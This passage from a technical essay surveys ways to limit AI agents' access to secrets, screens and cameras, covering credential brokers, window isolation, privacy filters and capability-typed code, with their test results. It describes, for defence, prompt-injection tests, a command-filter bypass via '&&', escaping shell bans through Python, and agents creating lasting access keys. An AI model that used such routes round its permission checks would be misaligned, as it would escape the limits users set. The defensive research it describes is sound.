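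Like most access tokens, a plain macaroon is a bearer token, which works for anyone who has a copy. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) consider it unsafe to give bearer tokens to a language model that communicates with outsiders who can influence it. Caveats limit the damage of a leak, because a thief who copied the macaroon above could read only one thread, and only until 15:00. It is still better to keep the token out of the model's context.

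### Passwords the agent never sees

A broker is a trusted component that holds a secret and gives the agent a narrower service. A password manager can act as a simple broker. When Chrome's agent reaches a login page, Chrome asks the user for permission and then signs in through Google Password Manager. Parker says the model has no direct access to the stored passwords. Gemini Spark also uses saved credentials with the user's permission, and Sood reports that sensitive actions still need approval.

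Both integrations let the agent into an account that the user had not already opened, after the user agrees. A password that never enters the model's context cannot end up on the provider's servers or in a message to an attacker, and nobody can try it on other sites where the user has the same password.

Hiding the password from the agent doesn't limit what it can read after login. The site sends the browser a cookie, and from then on the agent can open any page in the account. If the user approves a login to let the agent download one electricity bill, the agent can also see the payment details, the address and years of other bills.

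A logged-in session may even let the agent obtain a new secret. Some sites have a settings page that issues access keys to anyone who is logged in, so an agent could create a key there that would keep working after the user logged out. Programs that control browsers can also often read the session's cookies. A broker that hides the password but leaves these routes open still exposes other secrets that give access to the same account.

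To fix this, the permission must cover less than a login. The user could approve "download the March bill" instead of "sign in", and a broker could fetch the bill and give the agent only that file.

### CapSeal

CapSeal follows this approach for web APIs and for SSH, a protocol for running commands on remote machines. Jin and colleagues built it as a broker that runs on the same machine as the agent. The agent asks for a handle to a particular kind of request, and the broker makes the request itself, so the agent never receives the key.

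1. The agent registers with the broker over a local connection. The operating system tells the broker which process is calling, so the agent cannot claim to be another program.
2. The agent asks for permission to do something specific and names the secret it needs.
3. The broker compares the request with its policy. It can grant it, refuse it or require further approval.
4. If the broker agrees, the agent receives a handle, which it sends back with the details of the actual request.
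5. The broker checks the handle and the details, adds the secret, carries out the request and returns the result with any credentials removed.
6. The broker records what happened in a log designed to reveal later tampering.

The handle works only on the connection where the broker issued it. Each use must include a new sequence number, a one-time value and a current timestamp, so nobody can replay a recorded request. Handles can also expire or allow only a set number of uses. A leaked handle is therefore as harmless as a leaked label from a table of references.

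The permission for a web request specifies the method, the host and the path, and it can also prescribe the form of the data the agent sends. For Priya's thread, with a made-up mail service, it might be:

```
secret:   MAIL_TOKEN
method:   GET
host:     mail.example.com
path:     /threads/4182
uses:     1
```

The token may open the whole mailbox, but the agent can use it only to fetch this thread. A broker can therefore grant a narrow permission even when the service offers only broad tokens, just as the thread view in E narrowed a reference to the mailbox. Macaroons cannot do this unless the service supports them. But everyone who relies on the broker has to trust it with the broad token.

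With SSH, the broker runs the command itself instead of giving the agent a key or a connection that can use one. Each permission specifies the machine, the user and the beginning of the command, and limits the number of arguments. The broker also checks the remote machine's cryptographic identity, so an attacker cannot substitute another machine under the same name. One example in the paper caps the output at 2,048 bytes, or about a page of text, which would prevent the agent from reading a large database but not a password.

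Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baseline systems that gave the agent the secret directly. They ran real requests against local servers, with fixed prompts and scripted procedures:

| Test | Two baselines | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Web API key disclosed | 100% | 0% |
| SSH secret disclosed | 0% | 0% |
| Web key or SSH secret used outside its permission | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate requests completed | 100% | 100% |

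The systems differ only on the web API key. That result is clear but nearly inevitable, since an agent that never receives a key cannot print it. The baselines' 100% comes from fixed attack prompts, so it does not estimate how often a current model would reveal a key in ordinary use.

The tests provide little evidence about CapSeal's more interesting claim, that its restrictions prevent a secret from being misused. Neither baseline misused a secret in any trial, so the tests could not show that CapSeal reduces misuse. With this number of trials, the true misuse rate for any of the systems could still be as high as 3.7%. A better test would use attacks that succeed against the baselines and measure how many CapSeal stops.

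CapSeal adds little delay. Across 500 measurements, a web request took a median of 0.309 milliseconds through CapSeal and 0.160 without it. For SSH, the figures were 7.678 and 7.470 milliseconds. CapSeal was also faster than two other protective designs, but Jin and colleagues tested simplified versions of those, rebuilt from public descriptions. A model usually takes seconds to choose an action, so nobody would notice these delays.

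CapSeal's trusted base includes the broker, its policy, the store of secrets and the operating system. Jin and colleagues assume that the operating system keeps the agent out of the broker's memory and files. On an ordinary desktop, where programs under one account can often read each other's files, meeting this assumption probably means running the agent under a different account from the broker. The broker removes credentials from what it returns but leaves the rest. If the policy lets the agent fetch the entire mailbox, the agent can read every message even though CapSeal protects the mail token.

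### Who may lend a session

Everything so far assumes that a user is entitled to let an agent into their accounts. Amazon disputed this when Perplexity, an AI company, released its Comet browser in 2025. Comet has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. It takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. On Amazon, it works inside the customer's account.

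Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that it would not permit this. Much of the argument was about the user-agent string, a short text in which a browser identifies itself to a site. Perplexity chose not to indicate in the string that an agent was active, so Amazon could not easily block the Assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant off Amazon while the case went on. The court found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, and that private account information was reaching Perplexity's servers.

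The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the order on 4 August 2026. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote for a three-judge panel that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers. Amazon's servers communicate with the customer's browser, never with Perplexity's servers. The law punishes access by a person or a company, and the Assistant is a tool. The panel therefore concluded that the customer accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help.

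Amazon relied on an earlier case in which Facebook had won against Power Ventures, a company that sent messages through its users' Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop. Smith replied that the court in that case had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers, and had mostly considered whether the access was authorised. Smith also worried that, because the statute is primarily a criminal one, Amazon's reading might make customers who used the Assistant guilty of helping to commit a crime.

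For privacy, the ruling's treatment of screenshots matters most. The panel accepted that Perplexity may receive images of the customer's account and send back instructions, but held that this alone does not amount to entering Amazon's servers. On this reading, the anti-hacking law allows a customer to lend an agent their whole session and does not limit how much of the account the agent's maker sees, though other laws may. Smith stresses that the ruling covers only these statutes and facts, that it does not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and that the answer might change if a company had more control over its agent.

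Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block the Assistant and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The decision concerned a temporary order, and the panel sent the case back to the district court.

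Smith notes that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with customers. It could, for example, forbid agents, or require them to use a token that allows searching and ordering but not viewing past purchases or saved addresses. To offer such a token, Amazon has to know that it is dealing with an agent. Perplexity had good reason not to identify the Assistant as one, since Amazon wanted to use that information to block it. As long as services block agents that identify themselves, companies that make agents will prefer to use the customer's full session, which lets the agent see everything the customer can.

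## Screens and cameras: granting part of a picture

Agents such as Perplexity's Assistant work from screenshots, and it is much harder to give an agent part of a picture than to give it selected messages or files. A mail service stores each message separately, so a broker can fetch one thread and leave the rest. A screenshot is a single grid of pixels, with no record of which pixels belong to Priya's message and which to the bank tab beside it.

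Cameras raise the same difficulty. *Enabling Fine-Grained Permissions for Augmented Reality Applications With Recognizers* (Jana, Molnar and colleagues, 2013) gave the example of a frame from Microsoft's Kinect, a camera for games controlled by body movement. The frame shows the player's face, private drawings on a whiteboard and a medicine bottle whose label reveals an illness. A game may need only the position of the player's body, but permission to use the camera gives it the whole frame. Phones still worked this way in 2021, when *LensCap* (Hu, Iosifescu and LiKamWa) pointed out that an app with internet access and camera permission could silently collect the frames.

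The permission also covers things the user didn't foresee when granting it. Someone who allows screen capture at nine o'clock cannot know that a verification code will appear at ten. A camera can also capture people walking past who have not agreed to be filmed.

Designers have tried dividing pictures by source, so that an agent receives only what one program drew. They have also tried dividing them by content, with a filter that examines the whole picture and removes what the task does not need.

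### Windows that cannot see each other

A window system combines the windows of all running programs into one picture on the monitor. X11, for decades the standard window system on Unix, was designed on the assumption that these programs cooperate, so any program connected to the display can generally copy the entire screen. *Design of the EROS Trusted Window System* (Shapiro, Vanderburgh and colleagues, 2004) describes a window system for the capability operating system EROS that was designed on the opposite assumption and keeps programs isolated unless the user does something to connect them.

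To put anything on the screen, a program needs a capability called a session:

1. The program uses its session to create a window. It draws the window's picture itself, in a region of memory that it shares with the display server.
2. The display server can read this region but not change it. It copies the picture into the frame buffer, the memory whose contents appear on the monitor.
3. When the user clicks, the server tells only the session that owns the window under the pointer.

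Only the server can access the frame buffer, and a session has no operation for reading the screen or another program's window. A program cannot even read the window of a program it started. For example, a desktop menu can launch the mail program in a window inside its own but cannot observe what the user does there. Likewise, opening programs for the user would not let an agent see their windows.

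Copying and pasting needs an exception, because it moves data between programs. An X11 server cannot check whether the user authorised a paste, so a program can request the clipboard's contents at any time. The EROS server releases the data only after an action it can trace to the user. This is simple for Control-V, since the server receives every keystroke first. For a "Paste" item in a menu, the program covers the item with an invisible window of a special type. The server shows a distinctive pointer over that area and accepts a click only if that pointer has been visible for a minimum time. This prevents a program from moving a paste area under the mouse just as the user clicks on something else.

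The system has fewer than 4,500 lines of code, about a tenth as many as earlier secure window systems such as Trusted X and 2% to 5% as many as X11. Much of the reduction comes from making programs do their own drawing. There is little evidence about everyday use, because few common programs ran on EROS. The only usability test was a drawing by a four-year-old, which Shapiro and colleagues call inconclusive.

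An agent that reads the screen needs a view of another program's window, which this system does not provide. Such a view looks easy to add because each window already has its own picture in memory. The server could share the mail window's picture with an agent if the user asked it to. The agent would get only what the mail program drew, so a notification on top of the mail window would appear on the monitor but not in the agent's copy.

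### Sharing one window today

Current systems do something similar for video calls. When a website asks to share the screen, the browser shows the user a list of tabs, windows and displays, and the site receives only the one the user picks. Linux desktops that use Wayland, the successor to X11, show the user a similar list when other programs ask to share the screen. The list is a kind of powerbox, since picking an item also grants access to it.

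An agent granted access to a window can see whatever that window shows later. If the user shares the mail window and then opens a message from a doctor, the agent sees that message too. Sharing a whole browser window is riskier than sharing one tab, because the user can switch to a tab that shows their bank account.

Desktop agents in 2026 mostly limit access by application. Anthropic's consumer agent asks before it uses each application, refuses those on a list the user can edit, and blocks some sensitive types by default, including investment and cryptocurrency platforms. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also hides other visible applications when it takes control of the screen. The user's terminal window stays visible so the user can follow the work, but the software leaves it out of the screenshots. For the reply to Priya, the user could approve only the mail program, and the browser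 with the bank tab would be hidden until the agent finishes.

This is an improvement on a screenshot of everything, but the boundary is weaker than the one in EROS. iGeeksBlog's *Claude Code can now use your Mac in the background* explains that on a Mac, the user has to give the agent the system's Screen Recording permission and then approve individual applications. The operating system therefore lets the agent see the whole screen, and Anthropic's own software has to enforce the narrower limit. Users can also switch the hiding off, according to a guide from Panaversity. Codex reportedly fell back on a full-screen capture, which an agent with a reference to the mail window alone could not do.

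Whether the verification code reaches the model depends on how the software makes its picture. If it copies the display and leaves out certain windows, a notification from another program may still appear in the picture. If it builds the picture only from the windows of approved applications, the notification cannot appear. In either case, the agent sees everything visible in an approved application.

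Developers can instead give the agent its own screen. Anthropic's developer documentation has described a sandbox with a virtual display, which exists only in memory. The agent's screenshots cannot include the user's notifications or bank tab, because the user's programs draw on a different display. But for the agent to answer Priya, the user must sign in to their email inside the sandbox. This gives the agent access to the whole mailbox, just as signing in to a separate browser profile does.

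### A button that grants one photograph

No program draws what a camera sees, so a camera picture cannot be divided by window. A system can at least limit when the camera is available. In 2012 Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, in *User-Driven Access Control*, proposed that pressing the camera button should itself be the grant. Android apps at the time asked for permanent access when the user installed them, and iPhones asked once, the first time an app wanted something. In the new design the button belongs to the operating system:

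1. An app, such as a chat program, reserves a place in its window, and the system's camera service puts its own button there.
2. The system activates the button only after it has been fully visible in the same place for 200 milliseconds. The app therefore cannot cover it with a misleading label or move it under the user's finger at the last moment.
3. The user presses the button. The system accepts only input from physical devices, so the app cannot press it.
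4. The camera service takes a picture at once and sends the app that one picture.

The app never gains access to the camera itself. It cannot save the permission and use it later, when the phone is pointing at something else. For video, access lasts from the press that starts the recording to the press that stops it.

To find out whether ordinary apps could work like this, Roesner and colleagues went through the menus of 100 popular Android apps in late 2011. They found 143 uses of the camera, location, contacts and similar resources, and 62% of them followed directly from something the user did. Only five apps needed permanent access to anything, and none needed it for the camera. The design also matched what people expected, since most of the 186 people surveyed thought an app should not be able to use the camera before someone pressed the button.

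An agent that operates a screen presses buttons with artificial clicks, which the camera button in this design ignores. The agent could write a message in the chat program, but only the user could add a photo. This is a useful safeguard as long as the system can tell artificial clicks from the user's own. On a Mac, for example, a program with the Accessibility permission can click on the user's behalf. If the camera button accepted those clicks, an agent could grant itself as many pictures as it liked. The drawback of the design is that the user has to be there to press the button, which is impractical when an agent needs a new picture every few seconds, such as when it is watching for a delivery.

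A dishonest app can still trick people into pressing a button. Roesner and colleagues imagine a game of noughts and crosses in which the circles are really buttons that disclose the player's location. They also leave a picture's contents out of their design. A photo for the chat program includes whatever is in front of the lens, and the user who presses the button consents only for themselves, not for a colleague in the background.

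### A skeleton instead of a video

Jana and colleagues suggest the camera button for apps that take an occasional picture. For apps that need to watch continuously, they propose recognizers, which are parts of the operating system that read the raw video and pass on only the objects they find. The skeleton recognizer, for instance, supplies a model of the player's pose. An app asks for permission to use a particular recognizer instead of the camera, and the user can restrict it to a rectangle within the picture. The detector in the seL4 camera system, which reported only whether somebody was at the desk, is a very simple recognizer.

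The researchers checked how many existing products could manage with this. They examined 87 Kinect applications by using them or reading reviews, and worked out which recognizers would be enough for each:

| Recognizer | Share of applications that need it |
|---|---|
| Skeleton | 94.3% |
| Blurred image of the player's body | 25.3% |
| Hand positions | 5.7% |
| Voice commands | 3.4% |

These four were enough for 78 of the 87 applications. The others needed something unusual, such as the position of a basketball or a short clip of the player to share with friends. No application needed continuous video, although the system gave all of them the full stream.

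That is strong evidence of unnecessary access, at least for games with a fixed set of features. But a household agent gets requests like "where did I leave my keys?", which a system with these four recognizers can't answer. Someone would have to add a recognizer for keys or give the agent the picture.

Recognizers also make mistakes, and how much information a false detection releases depends on what the recognizer passes to the app. If a hand recognizer mistakes a lamp for a hand, the app receives a few meaningless coordinates, but a face recognizer that includes an image of the face may send the app a picture of part of the room. Jana and colleagues tested detectors from OpenCV, a widely used vision library, on photographs of objects. The face detector had a false positive rate of 10.6%. Blurring the pictures first cut this to 6% but raised the eye detector's rate from 35% to 83%. Detectors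 have improved a great deal since 2013, but they all still make errors.

Narrow permissions can also reveal more than people realise. The researchers showed 152 people a video of exactly what an app with the skeleton permission would receive. Afterwards, 80% knew the app could see the body's position, but only 47% realised it could also follow the hands.

Kim, Goutam and colleagues continued this work by studying 17 augmented-reality systems and 45 popular apps, then building Erebus, which gives such apps finer-grained access to sensor data.

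### Two scores for everything on the screen

A screen already has something like a recognizer, because applications describe their windows to screen readers, the programs that read a display aloud to blind people. This description, the accessibility tree, lists each button, heading and piece of text along with its role and state. Many agents use it alongside or instead of screenshots, because it is more reliable than locating buttons from pixels.

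The tree describes everything, including what the task doesn't need. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MINIM*, built a broker that trims it on the user's own machine before anything goes to a remote model. A small neural network gives every element two scores from 0 to 10:

- Sensitivity, *s*, is how much harm disclosure could do, regardless of the task.
- Necessity, *n*, is how much the current task depends on the element.

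A fixed rule then decides what happens to the element. With the thresholds that Yu and colleagues chose, it is:

```
n < 1               remove the element
n ≥ 1 and s ≥ 5     abstract it: replace its content with a placeholder
n ≥ 1 and s < 5     keep it unchanged
```

The table applies this rule to the request to tell Priya that Thursday works. The necessity scores are made up for illustration, while the sensitivity scores roughly follow the paper's scale.

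| Element | Necessity | Sensitivity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply box and Send button | 10 | 1 | Keep |
| Priya's name | 5 | 7 | Abstract |
| Text of Priya's message | 10 | 8 | Abstract |
| Previews of other messages | 0 | 8 | Remove |
| Title of the bank tab | 0 | 5 | Remove |
| Notification with the code | 0 | 10 | Remove |

The rule hides the code, the bank tab and the other messages, as the user would want, but it also hides the text of the message that the agent is supposed to answer. The agent can still write that Thursday works, because the user supplied that. If the user had typed "answer her question", the agent couldn't have done so. Yu and colleagues use almost the same example and say the email text stays visible. For that to happen, the network would have to score the text below 5, although their scale puts private messages at 8. Raising the sensitivity threshold to 9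 would show the message, but it would also show any home address or account number that the task seemed to need. Yu and colleagues also say that a placeholder replaces the code, whereas their rule removes it.

The network learned its scores from labelled examples, and the training penalised some mistakes more than others. With the settings in the paper, an error in an element's necessity score has this weight:

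```
weight = 1 + (s / 10) × (1 − n / 10)
```

The weight is 2 for the verification code (*s* = 10, *n* = 0) and 1 for the Send button (*n* = 10), so misjudging a secret that the task does not need counts twice as much as misjudging the button.

### What MINIM's test measured

Yu and colleagues tested MINIM on 662 pairs of a page and a task. The pages came from shopping, Reddit and Gmail environments, in which they had planted verification codes, password prompts, notifications and email previews. They measured leakage by multiplying sensitivity by length for each element the agent received but did not need for the task, then adding up the results. They compared MINIM with sending everything and with three simple rules that each kept a fifth of the elements.

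| Method | Task-critical elements kept | Leakage compared with sending everything |
|---|---|---|
| Send everything | 100% | 100% |
| Keep a random fifth | 22.8% | 19.7% |
| Keep the least sensitive fifth | 4.0% | 38.0% |
| Keep the most necessary fifth | 94.5% | 20.3% |
| MINIM | 94.9% | 10.1% |

Keeping only harmless elements discards nearly everything the agent needs, and most of what remains is useless. Sensitivity alone is therefore a poor guide to what an agent should receive.

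The comparison between MINIM and the rule based on necessity is less informative than it looks, because MINIM kept about 12% of the elements while the rule kept 20%, so MINIM had fewer chances to leak. In a further test that separates the two scores better, Yu and colleagues left necessary but sensitive elements fully readable, and leakage rose only from 10.10% to 10.14%. Nearly all of the measured benefit at the time of use came from removing unnecessary elements. This is partly because their definition of leakage ignores elements the task needs. Placeholders are meant to protect those elements, so they may well be valuable even though this measure cannot show it.

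The 94.9% includes elements whose text has been replaced by a placeholder, so Priya's hidden message would count as kept. The figure comes from comparing the filter's output with labels and does not show how often an agent could finish the job.

MINIM suppressed more than 99.9% of the planted codes, passwords and Slack notifications. Leakage was 1.9% on Gmail pages and 0.9% on shopping pages, but 13.5% on Reddit, where it is harder to tell public discussion from private details. When seven general language models were prompted for the same scores, leakage was between 19.4% and 31.2%, and the largest model leaked the most. All seven were open models, most were small enough to run locally, and some were already old.

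MINIM assumes a trusted local broker on a machine without malware. It also assumes that the remote provider carries out the task honestly but may search through whatever it receives. Yu and colleagues exclude active attackers, including anyone who plants instructions in a page. They also leave out what a provider could infer by combining many separately trimmed screens.

### Masking the picture itself

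Many apps have a poor accessibility tree or none, and a tree contains little information about what a photograph shows. Shen and colleagues designed CAPED for agents that work from phone screenshots. Before CAPED processes any screenshot, a small local model turns the user's request into a list of what the task needs. Each entry consists of an app, a subject and a type of subject. For "send a beach photo to Bob", the list would contain a beach picture in the gallery and a person called Bob in the messaging app.

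CAPED then processes every screenshot before it leaves the phone:

1. It identifies the app and applies a default. Settings screens stay visible, a gallery loses its pictures, and a list of chats loses both pictures and text.
2. It finds the separate pieces of text, icons and images on the screen.
3. It restores the pieces that match the list. For an image, a local vision model checks whether it really shows a beach.
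4. It masks the rest, and replaces names with labels such as `PERSON_1`. The same label appears in the copy of the request that the remote agent receives, so the agent can find Bob without learning his name.

To measure leakage, the researchers planted private facts in 28 tasks and asked a language model which facts it could infer from all the screenshots taken during a task. A score of 1 means the model could infer every planted fact the task did not need. Health, legal and financial facts counted most. The researchers scored only the tasks the agent completed, so that a filter could not improve its score by making the agent fail.

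| Method | Leakage | Tasks completed, of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.766 | 24 |
| Replacing names and other private text | 0.752 | 24 |
| CAPED without the list of needs | 0.028 | 9 |
| CAPED without restoring matching pieces | 0.124 | 21 |
| Full CAPED | 0.268 | 25 |

Replacing text hardly helped, because pictures and the arrangement of the screen still revealed the private facts. Strict masking protected privacy well but stopped the agent from completing most tasks. The full system struck a sensible balance between privacy and task completion, though about a quarter of the weighted private information still leaked. Results were weaker in real apps. On nine tasks in Gmail, Google Drive and Google Photos, leakage fell by only about a fifth, from 0.433 to 0.347. Nine tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, but these are the apps most like the mailbox with Priya's email.

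The agent also completed fewer tasks with CAPED. On AndroidWorld, a standard set of 116 phone tasks, it completed 77 without CAPED and 64 with it. Masks seldom covered the button the agent needed. More often, the changed picture led the agent to take a different route or run out of allowed steps. The agent was GUI-Owl-7B, a small model, and a stronger one might cope better. CAPED's processing added about 2.3 seconds to each step, measured on a research machine rather than a phone.

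Like MINIM, CAPED assumes that the user's device is trustworthy and that nobody is trying to manipulate the agent. It also treats any screen it doesn't recognise as public and shows everything on it, which Shen and colleagues acknowledge is a weakness. They chose this because many unfamiliar screens are harmless settings or menus, but a new banking app would get no protection by default. Requests without a named target, such as "find my latest receipt", also force CAPED to reveal a large part of the app.

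Two other projects from the same year divide the decision differently. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) describes a local system that labels each private region with its type, its risk level and whether the task needs it, then chooses how to mask it. *MaskClaw* (2026) can also ask the user, and it adapts its policy to the user's past behaviour. That makes sense for values that are routine in one setting and private in another, such as the same amount of money on an expense form and as a bank balance. Asking the user also risks adding to the prompts that people learn to click through.

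### Finding personal data on web pages

*WebPII* (Zhao, 2026) concentrates on detecting private data, which every masking system must do. Because screenshots of real accounts would have contained private data, Zhao had a language model recreate 408 page layouts from shopping sites as working code, filled them with invented customers and orders, and recorded where each item appeared. This produced 44,865 labelled images. Some show partly filled forms, so that a detector can learn to cover a field before the user finishes typing.

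The labels cover order numbers, delivery dates and purchases as well as names and card numbers, because these details can also identify people. Zhao cites research in which the shop and date of four card payments were enough to identify 90% of 1.1 million people.

A detector trained on these images, WebRedact, scored 0.753 on pages from Amazon, which it had not seen in training. The best method that first extracted the text scored 0.357. WebRedact takes about 20 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, fast enough for live video. A larger version scored 0.842 but took 312 milliseconds.

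The score is mean average precision, which combines how many items the detector finds with how many of its detections are right. A detection counts as right if the area its box shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. A box over half of a card number could count as right and leave the other half readable. The share of items the detector finds also matters more to a user than precision, since each missed item stays on the screen. In one of Zhao's tests that share was 73%, which is good for a small, fast detector but would still leave about a quarter of the items exposed.

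WebRedact does not take the task into account. It would mask a delivery address whether the agent was comparing prices or checking that a parcel was going to the right place. Zhao acknowledges that labelling all products and order details as potentially identifying may cause WebRedact to hide too much. For example, an agent asked to buy a particular lamp has to see it. The detector could supply MINIM or CAPED with regions to consider, but something else would have to decide which ones the agent needs for the task.

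### An exact boundary and a statistical judgement

Capturing a single window and filtering the whole screen can both keep a verification code from the agent, but they offer different kinds of assurance. Let *w*(*x*) be what the mail program has drawn in its window when the whole screen is in state *x*. A system that shares only this window guarantees that:

```
if w(x) = w(y), the agent receives the same picture in x and y
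```

Suppose *x* and *y* differ only in the six digits in another program's notification. The agent gets the same picture for both, so the picture cannot reveal the digits. This holds whatever the notification's appearance or language, even if no one has seen one like it before. The guarantee fails only if the window system has a fault.

A filter offers no such guarantee, because it depends on how a trained network scores the notification. Testing can show that the scores are nearly always right for notifications like those tested, but a notification with an unfamiliar design, or with the code written out in words, might still get through. A long task also gives the filter many chances to fail. If the code stays on the screen for ten screenshots, the filter has to hide it in all ten.

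The filter is therefore part of the trusted base, along with the software that captures the screen. The filter needs the complete picture to work, so anyone who takes control of it gets the complete picture too. The EROS display server is also in the trusted base, but a careful reader can check its 4,500 lines for mistakes, which nobody can do by reading the numbers that make up MINIM's network.

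The difference between limiting the grant and filtering the screen matters more when there is an attacker. Moving the bank's window outside the agent's grant works however persuasive an email is, but a filter has to read text that the email's sender wrote. MINIM's network considers each element together with its neighbours in the tree, so a carefully worded message might raise the necessity score of something nearby. CAPED is safer in one respect, because it makes its list from the user's request and an email cannot add to it. But an attacker could still write text that matches an entry on the list. Neither group tested such attacks.

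Exact boundaries rarely match what the task needs. The mail window contains Priya's message and the previews of twenty others, and the window system treats them all alike. A filter might distinguish Priya's message from the rest. For an agent that must watch the screen to act, it makes sense to use both, applying the window boundary first. The filter then never receives the notification or the bank tab, so even its worst mistake can disclose only what was visible in the mail window.

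Designers can also choose what happens when the filter is unsure. A mask passes on the whole picture except what it recognises as private, so any private details it misses remain readable. Passing on only what a recognizer finds keeps anything it misses hidden. The thread view in E does the same for mail. If it misses a message, the agent may have to ask the user about it, but no one else's email appears in the agent's context.

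## Making agents act through capability-safe code

The thread view keeps other people's mail out of the agent's context, but the agent still sees everything in the thread, which may be too much if the thread includes a confidential document. An agent can work on text without reading it if the model writes a program that reads the text instead. For example, to save the agenda attached to Priya's email, the model only has to name the attachment and a folder, and code on the user's machine can copy the file.

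A compiler can reject such a program before it starts, or an interpreter can stop it at the first forbidden step. Neither method requires trusting the model that wrote the program. But the check must depend on what the code can do, not on how it looks. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a fault in Claude Code in March 2026. The software compared shell commands with a list of forbidden ones, but when `&&` joined several commands, it checked only the first. Even without this fault, an agent that is forbidden to open a file with a shell command can often start Python and open it there.

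Type checking is more dependable. A type describes a value, such as a number or a piece of text, and a compiler rejects programs whose types do not fit together. In some languages, types also record what a piece of code can affect. Zhou and colleagues prove that any guarantee such a language gives for every accepted program still holds when a model writes parts of the program, as long as each part passes the type checker before it runs. The proof makes no assumptions about what code the model writes, so it covers hostile models as well as ones that make mistakes.

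### Capabilities in a function's type

TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types) applies this idea to object capabilities. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues built it at EPFL on Scala 3 and describe it in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026). Any agent that supports MCP can use it. The model sends short pieces of Scala code, and TACIT runs each one only if it compiles without errors.

In E, a function can use only the references it holds, but a caller cannot tell from the outside which ones those are. Scala's capture checking adds them to the function's type:

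| Type | Capabilities the function can use |
|---|---|
| `String -> Int` | None |
| `String ->{log} Int` | Only `log` |
| `String => Int` | Any |

The names in braces form the capture set, which the compiler works out from the code. The set may include a capability that the function never uses, but it never leaves out one that the function could use. A function with an empty capture set is pure, meaning it can compute a result but cannot write a file, contact a website or change anything else.

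Capture sets also make it possible to end a permission reliably. An agent asks for a folder with `requestFileSystem` and receives a capability that lasts for one block of code. Suppose the model tries to keep it for longer:

```scala
val later = requestFileSystem("/project") {
  () => access("/project/notes.txt").read()
}
later()
```

The block returns a function that would read the notes after the block ends. The compiler rejects the program because that function's capture set includes the file-system capability, which does not exist outside the block. A revocable forwarder in E would also reject the late read, but only when the program attempted it. TACIT checks file paths at run time and rejects requests for anything outside `/project`. It controls network access and outside commands in the same way, using lists of permitted hosts and programs.

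For confidential files, TACIT returns the content in a wrapper called `Classified`. Code can apply a function to the content through the wrapper's `map` method, which accepts only pure functions and wraps the result again:

```scala
secret.map(text => text.length)                  // accepted
secret.map(text => { notes.write(text); text })  // rejected
```

The second function captures the file `notes`, so it does not have the required type. The code would need another capability, which the agent does not have, to take the content out of the wrapper.

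Ordinary Scala has features that could defeat these protections, such as type casts, which can hide what a value captures from the compiler. Scala's *Safe Mode* documentation describes a restricted form of the language that bans these features from agent-written code. A library author can exempt a module by marking it `@assumeSafe`, for example to offer an email function that always asks the user before sending. The author then has to verify the module by other means, and it becomes part of the trusted base. Errors such as division by zero can also carry information out of a function. They are too common to track in types, so the program that calls the agent's code has to catch them at run time.

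The type system underlying safe mode has machine-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that safe mode itself still needs one. The Scala documentation describes capture checking as "still highly experimental and unstable".

### Summarising a contract the agent never reads

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a confidential merger contract. The agent's model runs on a provider's servers and TACIT treats it as untrusted, so the contract must not enter its context. A second model, running on a machine the user trusts, may read it. The agent writes:

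```scala
val summary = requestFileSystem("/deals") {
  val contract = readClassified("/deals/secret/merger.txt")
  chat("Summarise this contract in five sentences.", contract)
}
println(summary)
```

1. The compiler checks the program and finds that no confidential text can leave its wrapper.
2. The program opens the folder and reads the contract into a `Classified` value.
3. `chat` passes the contract to the local model, which has no tools, and wraps the answer.
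4. The block ends, and file access ends with it. The summary can leave the block because it is data and holds no capability.
5. `println` writes to two outputs. The user's terminal shows the summary, while the agent receives only `Classified(****)`.

If the user then asks how long the summary is, the agent can write `summary.map(_.length)` and print the result. The user sees the number and the agent sees asterisks again. An instruction hidden in the contract might spoil the summary, but the local model has no tool for sending the contract anywhere. Whoever installs TACIT must also ensure that the local model keeps no record that could influence later answers, because types cannot ensure this.

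The agent still learns the file's name and what the user wants done with it. It also cannot make decisions based on the contract's contents. If the user says "email the lawyers if there is a penalty clause", the agent's code can check for one, but the result stays in a wrapper, and the pure function that does the check cannot send email. A developer could add a tool that accepts wrapped text and sends it only to the lawyers.

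Priya's email could work like this too. The thread view would return wrapped text, the local model would write the reply, and the view's `reply` operation would accept a wrapped draft. Last week's remark about the doctor would then never reach the provider. But the local model would have to be good enough to write the reply, and the remote model would have little left to do.

### What the TACIT tests measured

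Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of secrets, such as passwords and internal documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, for a total of 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user tried to get the secrets directly, in six cases by impersonating someone in authority. They ran each model through all 131 trials with the wrapper and again without it.

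| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No secret in the agent's output, with wrapper | 100% | 100% |
| No secret in the agent's output, without wrapper | 98.5% | 91.6% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, with wrapper | 99.2% | 90.0% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, without wrapper | 83.3% | 88.3% |

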